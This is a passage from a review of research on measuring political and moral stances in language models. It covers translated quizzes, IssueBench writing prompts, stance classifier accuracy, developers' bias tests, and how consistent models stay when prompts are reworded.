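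Some differences persisted across every version, such as GPT-3.5's move to the right in French. On a second political quiz, however, the shifts appeared in different models. Levy Yeyati and colleagues conclude that language affects scores, but that no language consistently shifts them in one political direction. They do not claim that a model holds different beliefs in different languages.

Weeber, Ceron and Padó (2025), in *Do Political Opinions Transfer Between Western Languages?*, found much less variation. They used 239 statements from European voting websites in English, German, French, Spanish and Italian, and averaged the answers over several wordings. Overall positions did not differ significantly between English and the other languages. The clearest exception was environmental protection, which the models supported more in German, Spanish and Italian. The study kept only the six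 of 15 models that passed at least half of its tests of robustness to wording, which may have removed the models whose answers were most likely to change between languages. The result still fits the rewording experiment, because averaging over wordings keeps the effect of one unusual sentence from being mistaken for an effect of language.

They also trained two models on English text only to be more left-wing or more right-wing, and the answers shifted by almost the same amount in all five languages. This supports Debevc and colleagues' view that models use largely the same political associations in every language, at least for Western European ones. It is less clear whether this holds for a language like Romansh, in which Mistral often gave no usable answer.

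## Measuring opinions through ordinary writing requests

Many people ask chatbots for an essay, a speech or a blog post about a political issue, but they rarely ask them to fill in a voting questionnaire or decide a referendum. An evaluator can send a model hundreds of these writing requests and have a second model classify the stance of each text. The free-text Political Compass prompts also let models answer in their own words, but each one required a clear position. A plain request for a blog post about AI regulation lets the model support regulation, oppose it or set out both sides.

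### Prompts from real conversations

For *IssueBench*, Röttger, Hinck and colleagues (2026) assembled 2.49 million requests of this kind. They started with 1.77 million opening messages from five collections of chatbot conversations, and used keyword filters and GPT-4 to find about 32,100 that touched on politics. After a program grouped similar messages, they wrote a short phrase for each of 212 issues, such as "the legalization of marijuana". They also wrote a positive and a negative version of each phrase by adding words like "being a good idea" or "being a bad idea".

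About 8,700 of the political messages asked for a piece of writing. Four graduate students turned these into templates by replacing the issue with a blank and deleting any words that took a side. They kept everything else, including typos, so a request for "a positive poeem" about Donald Trump's indictment became a request for "a poeem" about whatever fills the blank. This produced 3,916 different templates. The experiments used 1,000 of them to make 636,000 prompts per model.

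Pairing every template with every issue often produces unrealistic requests, even though the templates and issues are realistic on their own. The full set includes requests for a spy film about carbon emissions and "a very bad and chaotic rap" about the ethics of the death penalty.

### How well a model can label stance

The classifier, Llama 3.1 with 70 billion parameters, sorted each text into one of six categories: only in favour, mostly in favour, neutral or ambivalent, mostly against, only against, and refusal. "Mostly" means that the text overwhelmingly takes one side but briefly mentions the other. To check the results, one of the researchers labelled 900 of the texts by hand. The table combines "only" and "mostly" on each side.

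| Human label | Classifier: in favour | Classifier: neutral | Classifier: against | Classifier: refusal |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| In favour (370) | 347 | 21 | 1 | 1 |
| Neutral (157) | 22 | 121 | 12 | 2 |
| Against (342) | 4 | 13 | 323 | 2 |
| Refusal (31) | 0 | 1 | 0 | 30 |

The classifier almost never confused support with opposition, but it labelled 34 of the 157 neutral texts (22%) as taking a side. In an earlier check on 500 texts, it did so with 39 of the 93 neutral ones (42%).

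In the larger check, it also labelled 34 one-sided texts as neutral, so the overall share of neutral texts came out almost exactly right. The errors can't cancel on an issue where a model always writes neutrally, because there are no one-sided texts to mislabel. At the rates in the table, 14% of the texts on that issue would be labelled as in favour and 8% as against. That is far too little to create a false majority for one side, but it would make the model look slightly opinionated.

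### What ten models wrote

Röttger and colleagues tested eight models in November 2024, including GPT-4o mini, and added DeepSeek V3 and Grok 3 mini in July 2025. They counted a model as having a default stance on an issue if at least half of its texts from prompts with the neutral phrase got the same label. All ten models had a default stance on more than 70% of the issues. GPT-4o mini had one on 180 of the 212 issues, of which 69 were neutral, 67 favourable and 44 unfavourable. It was unfavourable towards domestic violence and racism, for example, where few people would want balance. But its texts also consistently favoured gender-inclusive language and cutting carbon emissions, which are issues that divide Americans.

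A default stance describes many texts, and up to half of the texts on an issue can have a different label, so someone who asks for a single essay may get a different stance. The overall mix barely depends on which templates the evaluator picks. The researchers compared mixes using the Jensen-Shannon divergence, which is 0 for identical distributions and 1 for distributions with nothing in common. Using 250 templates instead of 1,000 made an average difference of only 0.001, equivalent to a shift of about 4 percentage points if half of a model's texts were favourable and half neutral. This is an advantage over a questionnaire with one wording, where changing a single verb can reverse an answer.

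On the same measure, the average divergence between any two models was at most 0.03, and Röttger and colleagues describe the models as strikingly similar. But two models would also diverge by 0.03 if one wrote favourable texts 50% of the time and the other 70%, with the rest neutral. The models differed most clearly on Chinese politics, where Qwen and DeepSeek wrote more favourably about China's political system than the others did.

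For 20 issues, the researchers could compare the texts with the votes of Democrats and Republicans on iSideWith, a website where volunteers answer political questions. They scored each model and party from −1 to 1 by subtracting the share of texts or votes against a policy from the share in favour. The models' scores differed from the Democrats' by 0.27 on average and from the Republicans' by 0.77. On eight issues, the models were more extreme than either party, partly because each model is a single writer being compared with many voters, who disagree among themselves. A model whose every text mildly favours a policy scores +1, while a party in which 60% of voters support it scores +0.2, however strongly they feel about it.

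### American and Chinese issues

*Bias in the East, Bias in the West* (Lim and Röttger, 2026) uses the same method in two languages. It covers 30 issues about China taken from American news and 30 about the United States taken from Chinese news. Three versions of each issue, 100 IssueBench templates and two languages gave 36,000 prompts. The table shows the percentage of favourable texts minus the percentage of unfavourable ones.

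| Model | Issues about China: English | Issues about China: Chinese | Issues about the US: English | Issues about the US: Chinese |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o mini | −22.2 | +13.4 | +11.6 | +19.0 |
| Llama 3.3 | −27.8 | −10.6 | +3.1 | +8.0 |
| DeepSeek V3 | −18.0 | +23.2 | −5.5 | −13.6 |
| Qwen 3 | −14.3 | +28.2 | −5.8 | −16.1 |

Lim and Röttger conclude that prompts in Chinese favour China and disfavour the United States. The totals support the claim about China for all four models, but they support the claim about the United States only for the two Chinese models, DeepSeek and Qwen. The American models, GPT-4o mini and Llama, wrote more favourably about the American issues in Chinese. The list of issues may partly explain this. For example, a text welcoming a summit between China, Japan and South Korea counts as favourable on an issue about the United States, but it doesn't express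 support for the United States. US policy on Taiwan and US involvement in the South China Sea were among the issues where language made the most difference for the Chinese models, but not for the American ones.

A model can also be consistent across languages on one issue but not on related ones. In *Bilingual Bias in Large Language Models* (2026), 15 of 17 models took inconsistent stances on Taiwan's sovereignty in Chinese and English. GPT-4o mini was one of the two exceptions, with a perfect score in both languages. Yet its balance on the China issues in the table differed by more than 35 points between the two languages.

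Pairs of trained annotators agreed less here, with a Krippendorff's alpha (a measure of agreement on which 1 is perfect) of 0.77 in English and 0.76 in Chinese, compared with 0.97 for the first set of IssueBench labels. Two of the researchers had assigned those IssueBench labels themselves, using guidelines that the research team had written, so the lower figures are probably a better guide to how often readers would agree on a text's stance.

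### When the issue phrase takes a side

One phrase has to fit every template, so its wording can push all the texts in the same direction. Chalkidis (2026), in *Templated or fully synthetic?*, built two sets of 2,700 prompts on six topics to find out how much this matters. The first set used hand-written phrases inserted into templates. For the second, Claude Opus 4.8 wrote whole prompts after seeing examples from real users. Both sets included requests for information, opinions and writing.

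Three people ranked a sample of prompts by how likely a real user was to have typed them. They put the real prompt first 39% of the time, Claude's 36% and the templated one 25%, with ties allowed. They agreed only weakly with each other, so this is modest evidence that Claude's prompts are more realistic than the templated ones.

Three judge models then scored the replies from −2 to +2, with 0 as neutral. The table shows how far GPT-5.4 mini leaned in the stated direction when the prompt was supposed to be neutral.

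| Topic and direction | Information: template | Information: Claude | Opinion: template | Opinion: Claude | Writing: template | Writing: Claude |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Climate change, towards urgency | 1.63 | 0.39 | 1.03 | 0.30 | 1.56 | 0.06 |
| Russia and Ukraine, towards Ukraine | 0.79 | 0.06 | 1.16 | 0.26 | 1.36 | 0.02 |
| Immigration, towards more of it | 0.00 | 0.02 | 0.09 | 0.02 | 0.46 | 0.00 |

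Across the six topics, replies to neutral templated prompts averaged 0.48 points from neutral, compared with 0.07 for Claude's prompts. Most of the gap came from climate change and Ukraine; on the other four topics, the templated average was 0.09. Chalkidis attributes the gap mainly to phrases in the templated prompts, such as "the Russian invasion and action in Ukraine", which already sounds like criticism of Russia. When the prompts deliberately took a side, the two methods differed by 0.41 points on average, but in no consistent direction.

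The two sets define "neutral" differently, so not all of these gaps measure an error in the templates. Claude's instructions described a neutral writing request as one that asks for "balanced, nuanced, even-handed content". A model that responds with a balanced essay is doing what the user asked, so the 0.06 for climate writing doesn't show what it would write by default. A neutral request for an opinion also had to come from a user who was torn. The comparison is fairest for requests for information, where "neutral" only meant neutrally worded. The gap for these requests was still 1.24 points on climate change and 0.73 on Ukraine, so the phrase can have a large effect.

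Chalkidis wrote new phrases for this test, so the size of the effect can't be carried over to IssueBench. But some IssueBench phrases may also slant the responses. "Helping the homeless" is hard to write against, and "the ethics of abortion" frames the topic as a debate. An evaluator could check for this by writing several phrases for each issue. Adding more templates wouldn't average out the slant, because every template would contain the same phrase.

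### The developers' own tests

OpenAI and Anthropic published their own tests in late 2025. Both measure slant and balance rather than the model's opinion, and OpenAI's penalises a model for presenting a political opinion as its own. Fortune (2025) reported on Anthropic's test in the context of the Trump administration's campaign against "woke AI".

OpenAI's *Defining and evaluating political bias in LLMs* (2025) describes about 500 prompts on 100 topics. Each topic has five prompts, ranging from an emotionally charged liberal question to an equally charged conservative one. GPT-5 grades each reply for five faults: dismissing the user's view, amplifying the user's slant, stating personal opinions, covering only one side, and refusing without a good reason. Scores run from 0 to 1, and lower is better. The worst scores for the older models were 0.138 for o3 and 0.107 for GPT-4o. The GPT-5 models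 scored about 30% lower than their predecessors.

Charged liberal prompts produced more bias than charged conservative ones. Some of this asymmetry may come from the questions, which differ in more than political slant. In one example, the liberal question attacks conservatives over bodily autonomy, while the conservative one asks why young women are "brainwashed" against having children.

OpenAI also estimates that fewer than 0.01% of all ChatGPT responses show signs of political bias. Those responses include nonpolitical ones, such as recipes and computer code. If one response in a thousand were political, nearly 10% of the political responses could be biased and the overall rate would still be below 0.01%.

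Anthropic's *Measuring political bias in Claude* (2025) uses 1,350 pairs of prompts, covering 150 topics and nine types of task. The two prompts in each pair request help from opposing political perspectives, for instance on Democratic and Republican healthcare policy. Claude Sonnet 4.5 grades the two replies together on whether they are equally detailed, engaged and well supported, which makes it possible to detect one-sided refusals.

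| Model | Even-handedness score |
|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 97% |
| Grok 4 | 96% |
| Claude Opus 4.1 | 95% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 94% |
| GPT-5 | 89% |
| Llama 4 Maverick | 66% |

Anthropic treats the top four as about equal. The Claude, Grok and Llama models ran with their system prompts, but the other two ran without one. Claude's system prompt included instructions to be even-handed.

Claude was grading its own replies, which could bias the results, so Anthropic repeated part of the grading with GPT-5. The two graders agreed on 92% of pairs, while human graders in a similar exercise agreed on 85%. But most pairs pass, so graders would often agree by chance. Two graders who each passed 90% of pairs at random would agree 82% of the time. The graders differed most over Llama 4, according to Anthropic's *Appendix to Measuring political bias in Claude*. GPT-5 sometimes passed a pair in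 which one reply sounded helpful and neutral but didn't do the task. Llama's low score therefore depends partly on whether such pairs count as equal treatment.

Human readers can also judge the slant of a model's answers. Stanford Graduate School of Business describes a study by Andrew Hall and two coauthors in which users overwhelmingly saw a left-leaning slant in some of the most popular models. This method doesn't need a model to grade the text, but the slant readers see may depend on their own politics as well as on the text.

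### Following a request or expressing a view

A model could get a perfect score for even-handedness and still have a strong default stance. It might write equally good essays for and against a carbon tax on request, yet favour the tax whenever the user doesn't name a side. Anthropic's pairs mostly test how evenly a model handles requests for opposing sides, and IssueBench's neutral phrases test its default stance.

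In IssueBench, both the side requested in the prompt and the model's default stance affected the texts. GPT-4o mini usually took the requested side on 167 issues when the prompt used a positive phrase and on 197 when it used a negative one. Across the ten models, the larger the share of purely favourable texts on an issue by default, the smaller the share of purely critical texts when the phrase was negative, with a correlation of −0.58.

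When a prompt names a side, the text is poor evidence of the model's own view. In the synthetic prompts that Chalkidis tested, users who favoured restricting immigration got writing from GPT-5.4 mini that leaned 0.85 points their way. When similar users asked for information, the same model's replies were almost exactly neutral. The difference was that the first group had asked for a one-sided text.

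Even a neutral request can push a model to take a side, because speeches and poems usually celebrate or attack something. A model that praises gender-inclusive language in a poem may be following the conventions of the form rather than expressing an opinion. Comparing its poems with its reports on the same issue would help distinguish these explanations, and Röttger and colleagues suggest studying such differences between templates in future work. The distinction matters less to someone worried about what millions of readers are exposed to, since they see the praise either way.

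## Judgements that stayed the same when reworded

In most of the experiments so far, models' answers changed with the prompt. In several recent ones the answers barely changed, mostly when models had to decide a case instead of rating a political proposition. The best designed of these recent experiments is about medicine.

### Fifty medical dilemmas

In *Do Language Models Share Your Doctor's Priorities?*, Chandak, Alkin and colleagues (2026) assembled 50 cases in which a doctor could defend either of two recommendations. In one, a baby born at 25 weeks has severe bleeding in the brain, the parents want every possible treatment, and the doctor must recommend either continued ventilation or comfort care. Twelve leading models answered each case ten times at a temperature of 1, and 25 American physicians answered each case once.

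Eleven of the 12 models gave the same recommendation all ten times on at least half of the cases. The physicians were much more divided, and in 24 cases neither option got more than 70% of their votes. The models were still about as consistent on those cases as on the others.

The researchers then tested three models (Claude Opus 4.6, GPT-5.2 and Gemini 3.1 Pro) on reworded cases. They picked out the phrases in each case that carried an ethical consideration, such as the treatment a patient prefers. They wrote ten paraphrases of each phrase at five intensities, changing from about 20% to 100% of the words, and put each paraphrase into the otherwise unchanged case. They also wrote a version that reversed the phrase's ethical content, for example by changing a patient's preference from treatment A to treatment B.

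| Change to the case | Decisions that differed from the model's usual one |
|---|---|
| None (the same text again) | 3% |
| Paraphrase, at each of the five intensities | Under 9% |
| Ethical content reversed | 23% |

### What the retest and the reversal add

The first row is a *retest baseline*, the rate at which answers change when the prompt stays the same. Without it, a reader would attribute every changed decision to the rewording. The baseline has to come from the same model because this rate varies widely between models. When Huang repeated identical yes/no questions days or weeks later, Claude Sonnet 4.5 changed 1.2% of its answers and GPT-5.6 Luna changed 14.4%. If rewording changed 10% of answers, that would be a clear effect in Sonnet but would fall below Luna's baseline.

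The 3% is probably slightly too low. The retest answers are compared with the model's "usual" decision, which is the majority of those same answers, so they look more uniform than they are. If a model favours one option 60% of the time, the minority in ten answers will average about 32%, but a fresh set of answers to the same text would differ from that majority about 44% of the time. Some of the gap between 3% and 9% would therefore appear even if wording had no effect.

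Chandak and colleagues report no significant difference between how often judgements flipped when prompts were paraphrased and when the same prompts were repeated (p = 0.58). Their test compares ranks, so a few cases that flip often could raise the average flip rate without changing the test result much. A small effect of wording remains possible.

The reversed version is a *reversal control*, a change that ought to matter. It helps detect a model whose answers stay the same only because it ignores the case. The models' decisions changed far more often under reversal than under paraphrase, so the ethical content was affecting them. It is harder to say whether 23% is the right rate of change under reversal, because a patient's preference is only one of several considerations and a good doctor might give the same advice either way. No physicians answered the reversed cases, so there is no human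 rate for comparison.

When the researchers also removed the instruction to choose, about 99% of replies still recommended one of the two options, whereas GPT-4 had given no valid answers to the PCT without a forced-choice prompt. The prompt still gave the model the role of an experienced physician, who would normally give advice.

This is strong evidence that the decisions didn't depend on how the case described a patient's wishes. The paraphrase test provides less evidence about the other parts of the prompt, because it kept the question, options and layout the same. Some decisions also depended on the model version, since GPT-5.6 Sol's majority recommendation differed from GPT-5.2's on 6 of the 50 cases.

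Even when a model's decisions stay the same, the values inferred from them can change. Chandak and colleagues inferred how much weight each model gave to autonomy, benefit, avoiding harm and justice, using labels for which values each option promotes. When physicians relabelled the options, the order of the four values stayed the same for only 2 of the 12 models, although the decisions hadn't changed.

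### Other moral cases

*The Fragility Of Moral Judgment In Large Language Models* (2026) applies a similar design to everyday conflicts between people, with 129,156 judgements from four models. Surface changes flipped 7.5% of verdicts, within the 4 to 13% that changed when the same prompt was repeated. Retelling the same conflict from another point of view flipped 24.3%, about the same share as the ethical reversal did in the medical cases. The facts stayed the same, but a model may trust whoever is telling the story, reasonably or not.

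A paraphrase test also depends on the paraphrases keeping the original meaning. *When Protection Overrides Consequences* (2026) tested whether models attend first to a living being or to an object. The researchers had a model rewrite 285 questions, discarded any rewrite that either of two judges rejected, which left 262, and inspected 50 by hand. They found no reliable shift in four models' choices. They measured how often the models chose the living being overall, so changes in opposite directions on individual questions could have cancelled out.

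Madur (2026), in *How Does Thinking Mode Change LLM Moral Judgments?*, compared five models with reasoning on and off (low and minimal for Gemini). In both modes, each model gave the same verdict on both wordings in at least nine of ten pairs. This is a small sample, and a model that would change its verdict on a quarter of all such pairs would still have about a 6% chance of matching on all ten.

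Across all 100 of Madur's scenarios, turning reasoning on changed 1 to 9% of the models' verdicts and 9 to 19% of the ethical frameworks, such as "utilitarian", that they named as the basis for those verdicts. Some of the change in frameworks is noise, because the named framework also varied between repeated runs on 4 to 22 scenarios per model and mode. Even so, an evaluator would get more consistent results by recording a model's verdicts than by asking which framework it follows.

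### Deciding and describing oneself

*Knowing But Not Doing* (Huang, Qin and colleagues, 2026), which covers ten models, reports a similar contrast. The models completed a standard values questionnaire by rating how well 40 short descriptions of people fitted them. They also answered 15,000 four-option questions based on requests for advice on Reddit, where each option expressed a different value, such as security or tradition. Across five versions of each prompt, the coefficient of variation (the standard deviation divided by the mean) averaged 9.3% for the questionnaire and 2.5% for the advice questions.

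The direction of the difference is plausible, but its size may be misleading. Each value appeared in about 6,000 of the advice questions and only about four of the questionnaire items, so averaging hides far more individual changes in the decision scores. The questionnaire prompts also varied in more than wording. One asked how much a description was "like me", while another asked how well it matched the model's "approach" and used different labels on the rating scale.

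The correlation between a model's questionnaire scores and its decisions was weak, averaging only 0.32, compared with 0.41 for people. This is a question of validity, so more consistent answers to the questionnaire would not settle it.

When the human participants saw the same scenario again with its options reordered, they repeated their choice 69.4% of the time, which is a modest baseline for judging the models' consistency.

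### Over 90% of the variance

On political questionnaires, the result most favourable to stability comes from Sakhawat, Islam and colleagues (2026), in *Political Alignment in Large Language Models*. They gave seven models the PCT and two other political quizzes, using ten prompt openings based on those of Röttger and colleagues. They then used an analysis of variance to estimate how much of the variation in scores was due to the model and how much to the opening.

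| Axis | Explained by the model | Explained by the opening |
|---|---|---|
| PCT, economic | 96.9% | 0.5% |
| PCT, social | 94.8% | 0.6% |
| SapplyValues, progressive | 90.1% | 1.7% |

The main exception was the authority axis of SapplyValues, where the model explained only 73%.

These percentages depend on which models the researchers chose. Grok 4.1 Fast scored +3.0 on the PCT's economic axis, while the other six scored between −2.5 and −6.3. Grok alone accounts for almost three-quarters of the variance between the seven models' averages. Without Grok, differences between the remaining six would still explain about 96% of the variance, going by the published averages and standard deviations.

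The last column also counts only the average shift that an opening causes across all the models. If "How do you perceive" moved one model to the left and another equally far to the right, its share would be zero. That opening did have opposite effects on GPT-3.5 and Mistral. Such opposite shifts are included in the unexplained remainder, along with random variation. The two can't be separated because each model took each test only once per opening. The remainder is under 3% on the PCT's economic axis but about 26% on the authority axis.

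A high share for the model shows that the models are far apart relative to the effect of wording. It doesn't show that each model stays where it is. Consider three invented models on an economic scale where negative numbers are left-wing:

| Model | Opening 1 | Opening 2 |
|---|---|---|
| A | −6.3 | −5.7 |
| B | −3.3 | −2.7 |
| C | −0.3 | +0.3 |

Differences between models explain 98.5% of the variance in scores, and the prompt's opening explains 1.5%. The models rank in the same order under both openings, but every model's score shifts by 0.6 points, which is enough to move C from left-wing to right-wing. A newspaper could safely report that A is to the left of C, but not that C is left-wing.

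Psychologists call the first property *rank-order stability*. *Stick to your Role!* (2024) distinguishes it from *ipsative stability*, which means that one respondent's values keep the same order, for example that a model still puts security above tradition in a different conversation. Neither requires the scores to stay the same, since both are correlations between orderings.

Gemini 2.5 Flash may be a real example of a score moving under a stable ranking. In a separate experiment, Sakhawat and colleagues gave it the PCT ten times with no opening at all, and it averaged −5.3 on the economic axis. With the openings added, it averaged −6.3. The standard deviation across the ten openings was only 0.23, so having an opening seems to have mattered more than which one it was. (The model behind the name could also have changed between the experiments.)

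### Earlier evidence, from 2024

*Beyond Prompt Brittleness* (Ceron, Falk and colleagues, 2024) tested models on 239 policy statements from voting-advice websites in seven European countries, along with paraphrases, negations and statements with the opposite meaning. It sampled 30 answers to each prompt and counted a stance as reliable only if the model clearly favoured one side and kept to it across these changes and when the order of the answer labels was reversed.

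Larger models generally did better. Ceron and colleagues measured agreement with Cohen's kappa. Like the related Fleiss's kappa, it is 0 when agreement is no better than chance. A consistent respondent should score near 1 on paraphrases and near −1 on negations.

| Respondent | Paraphrases | Negations | Opposite statements |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 2, 70 billion parameters | 0.89 | −0.36 | −0.34 |
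| GPT-3.5 | 0.65 | −0.30 | −0.25 |
| Six students | 0.90 | −0.69 | −0.65 |

The largest Llama 2 was as consistent as the students when statements were paraphrased, but far less consistent when they were reversed. Testing only paraphrases would have missed this difference. This reversal control is stricter than the medical one, because someone who agrees with a statement should always reject its negation, whereas a doctor's advice need not change when a patient's preference does.

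*Are Large Language Models Consistent over Value-laden Questions?* (Moore, Deshpande and Yang, 2024) found that models with at least 34 billion parameters were at least as consistent as the study's 165 human participants. The study used about 8,000 questions on more than 300 topics, written by GPT-4 and including paraphrases and translations. Consistency varied widely by topic. The largest Llama 3 chat model was almost perfectly consistent across related questions about women's rights, but almost as inconsistent as possible on euthanasia. The human participants' consistency varied by topic in much the same way.

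Moore and colleagues' comparison with people favours the models because it uses a model's probability for each option but a person's single answer to each question. A person who switches from "yes" to "no" gets the full penalty, while a model that goes from 60% "yes" to 40% gets a small fraction of it, even though its most likely answer has also switched. The same scoring may explain why base models seemed more consistent than chat models. A model that splits its probability evenly on every question, as many base models did on census questions, would look perfectly consistent.

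### Why these answers held when others moved

Newer models are a large part of the explanation. Sakhawat and colleagues come closest to testing this. They kept the Political Compass Test, its four options and much the same openings as Röttger and colleagues. Their models' economic scores had standard deviations of 0.12 to 0.40 across the openings. Ten scores usually span about three standard deviations, so the highest and lowest would be roughly 0.4 to 1.2 points apart, compared with 1.7 for GPT-3.5 and 2.4 for Mistral in January 2024. However, the surrounding prompt also differed, and total scores can hide reversals on individual propositions.

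The number of options probably explains less. A model that answers at random repeats itself half the time with two options but only a quarter of the time with four, so a 9% rate of changed decisions is a little less impressive in a two-option test. But Röttger and colleagues counted contradictions between agreeing and disagreeing, not between "agree" and "strongly agree", so having four options can't account for them.

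Judgements about concrete cases may be more stable because the cases contain more information. A medical case runs to a paragraph or more, so paraphrasing one phrase leaves the diagnosis, the prognosis and other people's wishes unchanged. The statement "All authority should be questioned" doesn't specify which authority, and a small change in the prompt might suggest a different one. Nobody has tested this explanation directly by writing the same political question as both a principle and a detailed case, then paraphrasing each.

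Within a single test, whether a judgement survives rewording seems to depend most on how consistently the model answers the original question. In *The Fragility Of Moral Judgment*, the less consistently a model answered an unchanged dilemma, the more often changes to the dilemma flipped its verdict, with correlations of 0.37 to 0.71 depending on the model. Public controversy is a poor substitute for this measure, since the medical models answered consistently on cases that split the physicians. The five models in Madur's test rarely changed their own verdicts when asked again, but at least one disagreed with the others on 21 of the 100 scenarios.

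A model can hold firmly to a poor judgement. *Consistency Is Not Validity* (2026) tests separately whether a verdict stays the same when the order of presentation changes and whether it holds up against the user's premises. Training models on moral arguments they had scored themselves made them more decisive but also more easily swayed.
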